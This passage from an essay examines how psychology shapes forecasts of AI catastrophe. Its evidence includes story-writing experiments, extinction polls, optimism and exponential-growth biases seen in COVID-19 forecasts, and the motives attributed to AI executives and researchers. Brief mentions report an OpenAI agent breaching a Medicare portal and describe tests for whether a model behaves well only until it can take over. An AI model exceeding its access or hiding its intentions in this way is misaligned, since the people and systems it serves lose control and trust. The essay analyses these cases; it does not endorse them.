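If the diagnosis is right, people who fear AI because they fear change should also fear other vivid futures, such as genetically engineered children. A commenter on Hanson's post said that he and many other people concerned about AI, including Yudkowsky, welcome new technologies in general but make an exception for superhuman AI. If that is typical, fear of change explains their views poorly, though it could still explain those of the wider public. The theory of near and far thinking is also flexible enough to fit almost any observation.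 In another post, *Is Loss-Aversion Far?*, Hanson suggests that people may dwell on the harms of future technology because losses weigh more heavily on them in far mode. If fear of the future can come from either a clear or a hazy picture of it, we can infer little from people's fear about which mode they are in.

### Bringing a distant risk closer

People can be made to feel closer to an unfamiliar danger, at least for a few minutes. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own life as if some event had happened. Participants fill in a form about their circumstances, and the system writes a personalized opening. They then continue the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

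The researchers ran two experiments, neither about AI takeover, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the US government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. One comparison group read a professionally written story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

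| Effect of writing the personalized story | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 means the typical writer felt closer to the issue than roughly 64 percent of the readers did. The method partly explains this result, because one question was whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and the writers had just spent six minutes imagining that.

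The effects on policy support are more informative because they differ so much. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years. This is a plausible guess, since they did not vary how settled people's opinions were. If it is right, a similar exercise about AI catastrophe would most influence people who had heard little about it, and would influence people with firm views less. The experiments also do not show whether any effect lasts, because participants answered immediately after writing.

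Vivid detail also put some people off. Of the substantive complaints about the satellite exercise, 37 percent were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". People could react the same way to detailed stories of AI takeover.

### Why so many worried people do so little

Surveys find widespread fear of AI, but there is little sign that most people act on it. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) adds that 48 percent wanted to pause development, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts such answers with a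 march of about 300 people in London that February, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

The contrast is less clear than it looks. The march took place months before Coxon's resignation and in a different country from the poll, and wanting a pause is itself a response to the danger. But AI also ranks low when people name the most important issues, as in the poll of American voters described earlier, so the contrast still needs explaining.

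In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about AI catastrophe fail to engage people, who avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. To find out which messages would move people to act, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short statements about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four statements and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Statements about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and statements about existential risk did worst overall. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six themes.

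Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They want these campaigns to succeed, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages fail. But they take the danger as established and look for psychological obstacles to accepting it. Their test cannot show that those obstacles exist, because a person who had calmly concluded that extinction is very unlikely would also prefer the message about jobs. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people any of them would bring to a protest.

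They discuss an awkward case for their view, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which roused the public about nuclear war. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This distinction is fair, and it supports the idea that lack of experience makes AI catastrophe hard to take in. However, the climate research suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation, since many people who think climate change is already happening where they live do little about it.

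Helplessness might explain more, since an ordinary person has almost no influence on the outcome. Respondents in Seismic's surveys in five countries described technological change as something that happens to them. People who feel that way could fully believe the warnings and still go to work as usual, because they think they can do nothing about the danger. Some may also stop thinking about the subject because it frightens them.

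Or the survey answers may mean less than they seem to. Respondents face no consequences for telling a pollster that humanity is doomed. SmarterArticles reports that 53 percent of American adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That is roughly twice the 27 percent of registered voters who called extinction likely in the 2026 poll. The samples and dates differed, but a firmly held belief should not vary this much between polls. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate and formed an answer from whatever the question brought to mind.

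Some people may have estimated the risk carefully and reasonably put it aside. Pollsters did not say what number "moderate" stood for. Someone who takes it to mean a 2 percent chance spread evenly over the next 50 years is estimating 0.04 percent a year, and could sensibly support regulation while worrying more about rent. It can also be reasonable to wait because a risk is far off. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that it is usually better to wait until a problem has taken substantial form, though he allows for exceptions. Neither reason applies to the people who consider extinction almost certain, unless they also expect it to be far off or beyond their influence.

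Of these explanations, the one with the most direct support is that telling a pollster you are worried takes little effort, because the percentages shift so much from poll to poll. Helplessness fits what people say about technology, but none of these surveys tested whether it keeps worried people from acting. Different explanations could also apply to different people who gave the same answer. The inaction therefore doesn't prove that the public is in denial or that nobody really believes the warnings.

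### Does a vivid risk become a better-judged one?

Campaigners want people to feel the danger, but a forecaster needs to know whether feeling it improves the estimate. A story about an AI takeover is about as easy to write if the true risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 10 percent. As evidence about the risk, the story therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however strongly it affects the reader. Added detail can even mislead, as it did the forecasters who judged a Soviet invasion of Poland. If a story has five steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all five happen is

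0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17 percent.

Other routes to catastrophe may exist, but one vivid story does not tell the reader how many there are.

Imagining an event can still teach people something true. Some participants in the satellite experiment realized for the first time how much they relied on card payments that a cyberattack might disrupt. Learning how bad an attack could be for them gave them a good reason to care more about preventing one, but no evidence about how likely one was. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use their system to make an invented risk feel personal.

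Working on a concrete problem is a more promising way to counter psychological distance than writing a concrete story. In *Near-mode thinking on AI* (2024), the researcher Olli Järviniemi describes a large shift in his thinking when he stopped rehearsing the standard arguments for AI risk and started working on practical problems. One was designing the exact tests that would show whether a coming model was capable enough to behave well only until it could take over. Such tests can come out either way, whereas participants in the As-If Machine experiments wrote stories in which the harm had already happened. But the shift did not necessarily improve his judgment, since someone who looks for signs of a takeover every day may come to find one easier to imagine. Neither Järviniemi's account nor the As-If Machine experiments compared people's forecasts with what later happened.

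## Wishful thinking and misjudged growth: the pandemic evidence

Forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot yet be checked against outcomes, but the COVID-19 pandemic produced thousands of forecasts about a new and fast-growing danger whose outcome is now known. Many of the early pandemic forecasts were far too low. One possible reason is desirability bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for the outcome one hopes for. Another is that people are bad at judging growth, regardless of what they hope.

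### Hoping and expecting

People's wishes are hard to separate from their prior beliefs, since people often expect what they hope for. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated the two by studying the 2016 US presidential election, when many people who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to. They recruited 900 Americans before the vote and analyzed the answers of 811, half of whom wanted one candidate and expected the other. Participants rated on a scale how sure they were of the winner. They were then randomly assigned to read about polls favoring either Clinton or Trump, and rated their confidence again. For a Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win, a poll favoring Trump was welcome but contradicted their belief.

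People moved further toward the polls when the polls favored the candidate they wanted, whichever candidate they had expected to win. They moved less when the polls confirmed their expectations, apparently because many were already almost certain and couldn't become much more so. Among the 370 people who started out less confident, the median shift was 3.1 points on a 100-point scale when the polls favored the candidate they wanted and 0.7 points when they didn't. Whether the polls confirmed expectations made hardly any difference in this group.

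This is good evidence that wishes affect beliefs, though the effect is small. The researchers could not assign wishes to people, so a Trump supporter might have discounted a poll favoring Clinton for another reason, such as a belief that pollsters miss Trump voters. But that belief would explain a bias only among Trump's supporters, and Clinton's supporters showed a similar bias once the researchers excluded people who were almost certain at the start.

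The news a person will welcome is not always obvious. Tappin and colleagues discuss a study by Sunstein and others in which strong believers in man-made climate change revised their beliefs more after hearing that warming would be faster than expected, while weak believers revised more after hearing that it would be slower. An activist who doesn't want a hotter planet may still want to be right. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change longitudinally predicts low pro-environmental behaviour* reports one study in which 43 percent of participants gave more weight to good news about the climate and 48 percent gave more to bad news. An alarming AI incident could likewise please someone who has warned of such incidents for years, even if that person hopes humanity survives.

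### The dispute over optimism

If people were naturally optimistic about danger, that might explain why some of them dismiss AI risk. The best-known evidence for such optimism is *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011), in which 19 people estimated how likely they were to experience each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average probability for people like themselves, and in a second session they estimated all 80 again. For each percentage point of difference between their first estimate and the average, they revised their estimate by about 0.72 points when the news was good and 0.33 points when it was bad, though they remembered both kinds of news equally well.

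Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, call this pattern a statistical artifact. One difficulty is that a person can have good reasons for thinking that their own risk differs from the average. Suppose a woman puts the chance of being robbed at 10 percent for herself and 40 percent for the average person. Her own odds are 1 to 9 and the average person's are 2 to 3, so hers are one sixth as high. She then learns that the average is really 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. If she still thinks her odds are one sixth of the average, they are now

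3/7 × 1/6 = 1/14,

which is a probability of about 7 percent. The experimenter sees that she said 10 percent, heard 30 percent and then lowered her estimate, and concludes that she ignored bad news. But it was good news, since the average risk was lower than she had thought, and she responded to it correctly. When Shah and colleagues compared people's revisions with what Bayes' rule requires, they found no optimistic bias in five experiments, though they concede that every available method of analysis has serious weaknesses.

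Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that few answers are misclassified in this way and that the bias remains after correcting for them. They also criticize Shah and colleagues' tests with pleasant events, in which people had seemed pessimistic. Most of those events were rare, so people who overestimated their chances had larger errors to correct than people who underestimated them. Unlike with unpleasant events, lowering an estimate for a pleasant event, such as winning a prize, is a response to bad news, so these larger corrections looked like pessimism. Simulated people with no bias showed the same apparent pessimism.

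Researchers have argued for years about whether this optimism bias is real. *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017) found optimism using half of Shah and colleagues' events, but with only 51 participants. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) found the same apparent bias for neutral events, which give people nothing to be optimistic about. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) then tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no bias. The effect may be real, but it depends too much on the choice of events and analysis to support the claim that people who think AI is safe are just showing normal human optimism. These experiments also concern personal misfortunes, and people may reason differently about a disaster that would strike everyone.

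Even if the bias is real, it may not be constant. For *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) tested 123 people in France between 2019 and 2022. Those tested before the pandemic responded more to good news than to bad. The bias was absent in groups tested during the first lockdown and in May 2021, mainly because people responded less to good news, but it was present again in a group tested in June 2022. If optimism fades when danger is all around, it would be a poor explanation for why people who think they are living through an emergency stay calm.

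### Misjudging growth

Someone can also dismiss a growing danger because of an arithmetic error. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge a process that multiplies as if it grew by equal amounts. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days.

| Day | Equal steps of 1,000 | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
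| 9 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 16,000 |
| 15 | 6,000 | 32,000 |

After three days, the two processes look identical. After 15 days, one is more than five times as large as the other, and after 30 days the figures would be 11,000 and 1,024,000.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans conducted in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, people guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 46 percent. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they weren't simply playing down the number of infections.

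In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases double every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than those who had not read it. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half made the estimate in five three-day steps. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who guessed in one go, and they supported distancing and lockdown more. The evidence for the change in support is moderate (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024), but it appeared in both experiments. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, also reports that teaching people about exponential growth reduced the bias and raised support for anti-corona measures.

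The third study shows most clearly that people can make this error without a motive. Both halves had the same facts and presumably the same hopes, and differed only in whether they did the sum in stages. Other research finds that the bias persists when people are paid for correct answers, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that it occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. A person who dismissed the virus in early March 2020 may therefore have misjudged its growth without being in denial or influenced by party loyalty. If bad arithmetic was the whole problem, going through the table above should have changed their mind. Someone who followed the arithmetic and immediately found another reason not to worry would be a better candidate for motivated reasoning.

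Error and motive can also occur together. In the first study, conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues attribute this to President Trump's incorrect remarks about the virus but did not test that explanation. Conservatives could have believed him because they wanted to or because they trusted him to know.

Correcting the bias doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Confirmed US cases rose roughly sevenfold in 15 days, from under 70,000 on March 25 to about 460,000 on April 9. Doubling every three days would have produced a 32-fold increase. Lockdowns and voluntary caution had slowed the spread, and limited testing may have hidden some of it. Someone who assumed cases would rise by the same number every three days would have predicted a sixfold increase and come much closer than someone who expected the doubling to continue.

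### Too calm and too alarmed

Officials were often too reassuring in the first weeks. On February 1, 2020, the US surgeon general told Americans that the risk from the coronavirus was low and the risk from flu was high. That was true that day, when the country had fewer than ten confirmed cases, but it was a poor guide to the risk in March. On February 26, Trump said that the 15 known cases would soon be "down to close to zero".

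Specialists underestimated the growth too. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) surveyed infectious disease modelers each week from February to May 2020. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast of US cases at the end of the week was on average 51 percent too low. In the next nine, the average error was 2.5 percent. Ignorance of the mathematics is an unlikely explanation, because the modelers worked with exponential growth for a living. They had very little data, because the country was hardly testing anyone.

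Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) made a larger comparison in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* In April 2020, they asked 140 British experts (mostly statisticians, modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists) and 2,086 members of the public four questions about what would happen by the end of the year. For each answer, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true value. If they had judged their own uncertainty well, about 75 percent of the ranges would have contained it.

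| | UK deaths | UK infections | Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | Deaths per 1,000 infected, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median forecast | 30,000 | 4,000,000 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Public's median forecast | 20,000 | 250,000 | 40 | 50 |
| Best estimate of the outcome | 75,346 | 6,385,254 | 11.8 | 4.55 |
| Experts' ranges that contained it | 36% | 40% | 57% | 42% |
| Public's ranges that contained it | 10% | 8% | 20% | 10% |

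The experts did better than the public on every question but were still badly overconfident. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only slightly better than the rest, with ranges that contained the outcome between 10 and 27 percent of the time. The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, so the results may not apply to the scientists who advised the government.

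The public expected far too few infections but thought the virus more than three times as deadly in Britain as it was, and neither hope nor fear alone easily explains both errors. People may simply have relied on the numbers in the news. In early April, about one in nine Britons with a confirmed infection had died, because hospitals were testing mainly the very ill. Someone who took the confirmed cases for all the infections would have made both mistakes. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which found similar underestimates of the pandemic's scale in a British survey in March, suggests that officials had not communicated clearly enough.

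Later in the year, many people still greatly overestimated how dangerous the disease was to an infected person. In a December 2020 poll by Franklin Templeton and Gallup, 35 percent of American adults said that at least half of infected people needed to go to the hospital. The true figure was probably between 1 and 5 percent. In May, Pedro Bordalo and colleagues had found that Americans' estimates of their own health risk from the virus fell sharply with age, although the real risk rises steeply. Young people in particular greatly overestimated their danger.

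The errors also differed by party. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day and found that counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 reduced their movement and visits 14 percent less than counties that had voted for Clinton. The gap widened between March and May 2020, and local case numbers, income and population density did not account for it. But in the Gallup poll, 41 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans gave the greatly inflated answer about hospitals. Identity-protective cognition could explain both patterns, but so could good-faith trust in different news sources.

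Experts can also overestimate an epidemic. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, in which only 37 percent came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths. Of seven forecasts that described a best case, four still predicted more deaths than occurred. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by the following January if nothing changed. Aid then arrived, people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the whole epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The projection was conditional, so it was not exactly wrong, but anyone who treated it as a prediction was far too alarmed.

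Forecasters underestimated COVID-19 and overestimated Ebola, but in both cases their ranges were too narrow. On March 16 and 17, 2020, 18 of the modelers in McAndrew and Reich's surveys gave the largest number of US cases they thought possible by March 29, and the actual count exceeded the figures given by 15 of them. Pooling the forecasts helped. When McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities each week, the group's 90 percent range contained the outcome in all 13 weeks, because a few people had taken very high numbers seriously.

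### From case counts to AI

AI capabilities have also grown exponentially on some measures. In 2025, the research organization METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If a system can do one-hour tasks today, five more doublings would bring it to 32-hour tasks in just under three years. Someone who expects task length to grow by one hour every seven months would predict six-hour tasks. Exponential growth bias could therefore lead people to dismiss AI risk even if they have no wish to dismiss it, and it may be one reason forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

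The comparison with early case counts holds only if the doubling continues, which is less certain for AI than for a virus in its first weeks. Epidemiologists know that infections multiply because each infected person infects several others, and that they stop multiplying when people become immune or avoid one another. AI progress depends on spending, computer chips and new ideas. AI systems that do AI research could speed it up, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow it down, but nobody has a well-tested model of how these factors combine.

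Case counts also measured something close to the harm itself, since twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many deaths a few weeks later. No such rule connects the length of tasks an AI can do with the probability that people lose control of it. A system that can work alone for a month might be dangerous, or it might reliably do what its users want, so even a correct forecast of capabilities doesn't give the chance of a catastrophe.

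In January 2020, an epidemiologist could also look back at the 1918 influenza, SARS and Ebola. Those outbreaks pointed to different levels of severity, but they showed what was possible. The weekly counts then let modelers learn from their errors within a month. Forecasters of AI takeover have no past cases to consult and no such quick way to correct their errors.

A person who predicts that AI progress will level off might be right, or might be predicting it for bad reasons. An engineer who does not want to think about the dangers of her work could predict a plateau without being able to name a cause. Fear can lead to the same prediction, as when an investor who has borrowed heavily to build data centers dreads a slowdown so much that he sees one in every disappointing new model. A forecaster would make a sounder prediction by naming the limit, such as the supply of electricity, estimating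 when AI developers will reach it, and describing what AI could do by then.

Almost everything that doubles levels off eventually, but it is easy to forget that this may happen too late to help. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment for mathematics classrooms* uses a well-known puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a pond after 60 days. The algae cover less than a thousandth of the pond on day 50 and half of it on day 59. Someone who said on day 50 that the growth must stop would be right, because the pond is finite, but the algae would still cover all of it ten days later.

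People can predict that progress will continue for equally varied reasons. A patient with an incurable disease may believe it because she needs a cure, and a person who lies awake thinking about AI takeover may believe it because every new model feels like another step toward disaster. A third person may have checked whether spending and chip production can keep growing at the current rate, and may be ready to lower the forecast if the next few systems fall short. All three could make the same forecast, so one would have to ask what would change it to find out which of them is reasoning well.

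## Money, career, status and meaning: the motives attributed to experts

People who accuse AI experts of bias usually point to concrete motives, such as salary, shares, reputation or friendships, rather than to hope or fear. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, warns that everyone with a story about extinction "is selling you something", but then promises "the most magical age in human history", which also sounds like a sales pitch. None of these motives would make a claim about AI false, but they matter to anyone who has to rely on an expert's judgment.

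### Warnings as advertising

The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI companies have spent vast sums, and to earn them back they need investors and customers to think the technology is extraordinarily powerful.
2. No technology seems more powerful than one that could wipe out humanity.
3. Warnings of extinction therefore help to sell AI.

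Serazio considers the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not", and grants that the risks may be real. His conclusion is about the effect of the warnings, so it could hold even if everyone who gives them is sincere and right.

OpenAI and Anthropic need investors, since both are considering huge share offerings, but it is less clear that talk of extinction attracts any. A business that wants software to handle its invoices needs the software to be reliable, and is unlikely to be reassured to hear that the maker might lose control of it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is deeply suspicious of the executives but mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. That is weak evidence that the warnings put investors off, because other news also moves share prices and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded.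 A better test would be to show investors the same company accounts with and without a warning of extinction, and ask what they would pay for the shares.

### Rules that shut out rivals

According to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the most popular suspicion is that the companies want regulation. The reasoning is:

1. Safety rules are a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones.
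2. The large AI companies know this.
3. They therefore exaggerate the danger so that governments will impose such rules.

If testing and paperwork cost every AI developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers can avoid this disparity by exempting small developers. A company can also support a rule for other reasons, even if it knows the rule would hurt its rivals.

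If a company wants rules that protect it from competition, we would expect it to favor rules that bind its rivals and resist equally strict rules for itself. In September, several chief executives called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Slowing only the leading companies could let their rivals catch up, while stopping every company where it is would preserve the leaders' advantage. A suspicious reader can check which effect a given proposal would have.

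The backlash also has financial backers. Johnston linked it to industry-affiliated political groups, including Leading the Future, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funds some of this advocacy. An investor in many young AI companies could lose a lot from strict licensing, so the same interest in profit could lead one firm to exaggerate the danger and another to dismiss it. Johnston thinks the accusation applies to the accusers as well as their targets, and he grants that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism.

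### Distraction from present harms

Whatever the executives believe, Lennard thinks talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She also finds it suspicious that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as Americans of different political views were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. But the executives also spoke within a week of Coxon's resignation, when extinction was getting heavy news coverage, and that innocent explanation fits the timing just as well.

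The charge also assumes that attention to extinction comes at the expense of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment counts against this, because people who read headlines about catastrophic risks became no less concerned about bias or misinformation. Legislators have limited time, however, and if they spend a session on superintelligence, they may not address data centers.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a similar complaint that doesn't depend on a hidden motive. After an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, he argued that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. He would be right if the companies were neglecting ordinary security in favor of research on superintelligence, which one could check from their budgets and staffing. A concerned person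 might see the same breach as a sign that companies already struggle to control their systems, and both views could be correct.

### Were the leaders worried before they had companies?

Alexander calls the stories about a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

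To show that outsiders worry too, Alexander cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning and began campaigning about the danger in 2023. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the worry, but it doesn't quite show that outsiders are as worried as insiders. That would require company researchers' answers to the same survey question. The line between insiders and outsiders is also blurry, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out, and other people on Alexander's list used to work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

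The history of the leaders' views is better evidence. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation that fills 62 pages. Shares in a company that did not yet exist cannot have caused what he believed then. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

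His early belief may, however, help explain why he founded a company. Someone who thought AI would be immensely powerful and dangerous had a reason to want a careful company leading its development, while someone who expected AI to remain a minor tool had little reason to build a company around the prospect of superintelligence. The founders of AI companies could therefore be unusually worried even if running a company had no effect on their beliefs.

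Alexander's evidence shows that Amodei didn't invent the danger for money, but money may still influence how loudly he warns about it now, or what he thinks should be done about it. The belief that most clearly serves the founder of an AI company is that AI is dangerous and that the founder's own company must therefore build it. The first part alone would be a reason to close the company. Amodei's record from 2013 supports his sincerity about the first part, but it is little evidence of whether he would have accepted the second if he'd had nothing to gain from it. Coxon told Axios there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

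### How selection mimics bias

The founders are an example of a selection effect, a pattern caused by who joins a group rather than by how their beliefs change once they are in it. Selection can produce the same differences that people attribute to salaries. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent, and the other 8,000 put it at 2 percent. The worried researchers are more likely to join safety organizations, and the others to join companies that sell AI.

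| | Put the risk at 30% | Put the risk at 2% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 7.6% |
| Joined a safety organization | 200 | 40 | 25.3% |
| Joined a company that sells AI | 20 | 400 | 3.3% |

The average estimate in the safety organizations is more than seven times the average in the companies, even though nobody in the example changed their mind. A skeptic could still say that the safety researchers' jobs had made them alarmists, and a concerned person could say that the engineers' pay had made them complacent.

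Selection continues after people have joined an organization. If employees who become worried tend to resign, those who stay will be calmer on average, even if none of them has become calmer. Selection also affects whom the public hears, since a researcher who is sure of disaster or safety makes a better television guest than one who is undecided. But selection doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because people's wishes may have shaped their beliefs before they chose an employer.

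Anthropic's survey, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In August 2026, the survey asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
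| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (adults with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Median growth of the US economy in 2030 | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model, rather than asking for the figures directly. Differences in how much time people thought AI saves contributed most to the gap.

The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore doubt that the staff have a different theory of the economy, and think they have had a different experience of AI. This is plausible, since many people at an AI company write software, which AI does well, and they probably get more practice with the tools than most workers do.

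But selection would also produce the gap, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic. Motivated reasoning would too, since shares in Anthropic should be worth more if AI makes Nobel-level discoveries. The similar reasoning about jobs doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because people's wishes could affect what they expect AI to do without affecting what they infer from it.

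Anthropic could learn more by asking employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later. A gap on the first day would come from selection or from wishes they already had. If the gap then grew among employees with shares but not among contractors without shares who used the same tools, that would suggest money was the cause. If it grew equally in both groups, experience would be the better explanation. The answers still would not show how likely employees think catastrophe is, because the questions are about what AI can do and what happens to jobs. A person who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may think the chance of catastrophe is high or low.

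### What a costly resignation shows

Insincere claims are easy to make, so listeners look for costly signals, actions that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he says in Mills (2026), *Scoop*. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

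These resignations are strong evidence of sincerity, because a person who privately thought AI was safe would be unlikely to take such a loss just to advertise a former employer. The evidence isn't perfect. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and his warning could raise their value if warnings of extinction are good advertising, or add to his losses if they frighten investors. He also gained a very large audience, and people sometimes give up money for attention or for the respect of their friends.

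Resignations are much better evidence that the people resigning are sincere than that the risk is large. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 researchers. If AI is very dangerous, 2 in every 1,000 will resign in protest. If it is fairly safe, 1 in every 1,000 will still resign because they sincerely but wrongly think it dangerous. That makes about ten resignations in the first case and about five in the second. The chance of at least one is over 99 percent either way, so the news that somebody has resigned should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. The number of resignations is more informative if we know how many people had the opportunity to resign and how many would do so over a false alarm, but nobody knows the second figure for real AI companies.

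Hubinger took a different kind of risk by staying at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet. An employee who wanted to advertise Anthropic as the careful company would be unlikely to say that. A skeptic may ask why he still works there if he believes it. He might answer that he can do more about the danger from inside. That answer is reasonable but also convenient for him, so his decision to stay doesn't reveal his motive.

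Skeptics can send costly signals too. A researcher who concluded that the danger was slight and gave up a well-paid job at a safety organization would be as credible as Coxon, though the news would probably attract fewer readers. Buying shares in an AI company is a poor signal of confidence that humanity will survive, because shares have value only if people are around to trade them. Even an investor who put the chance of extinction at 20 percent could sensibly buy some.

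### A sense of mission

Since people do give up money over AI risk, some critics look for other rewards. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) describes a ceremony about the possible end of humanity, which nearly 500 people attended in Berkeley in December 2025. It was a Secular Solstice, a yearly event of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking. Many people in AI safety come from this community. There was a choir, and the lights dimmed one by one. At the darkest point, the organizer, Raymond Arnold, told the audience in a breaking voice that he didn't think "we're gonna make it".

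Put as an argument, the charge is:

1. The community gives its members friends, rituals, jobs and a part in the most important story in history.
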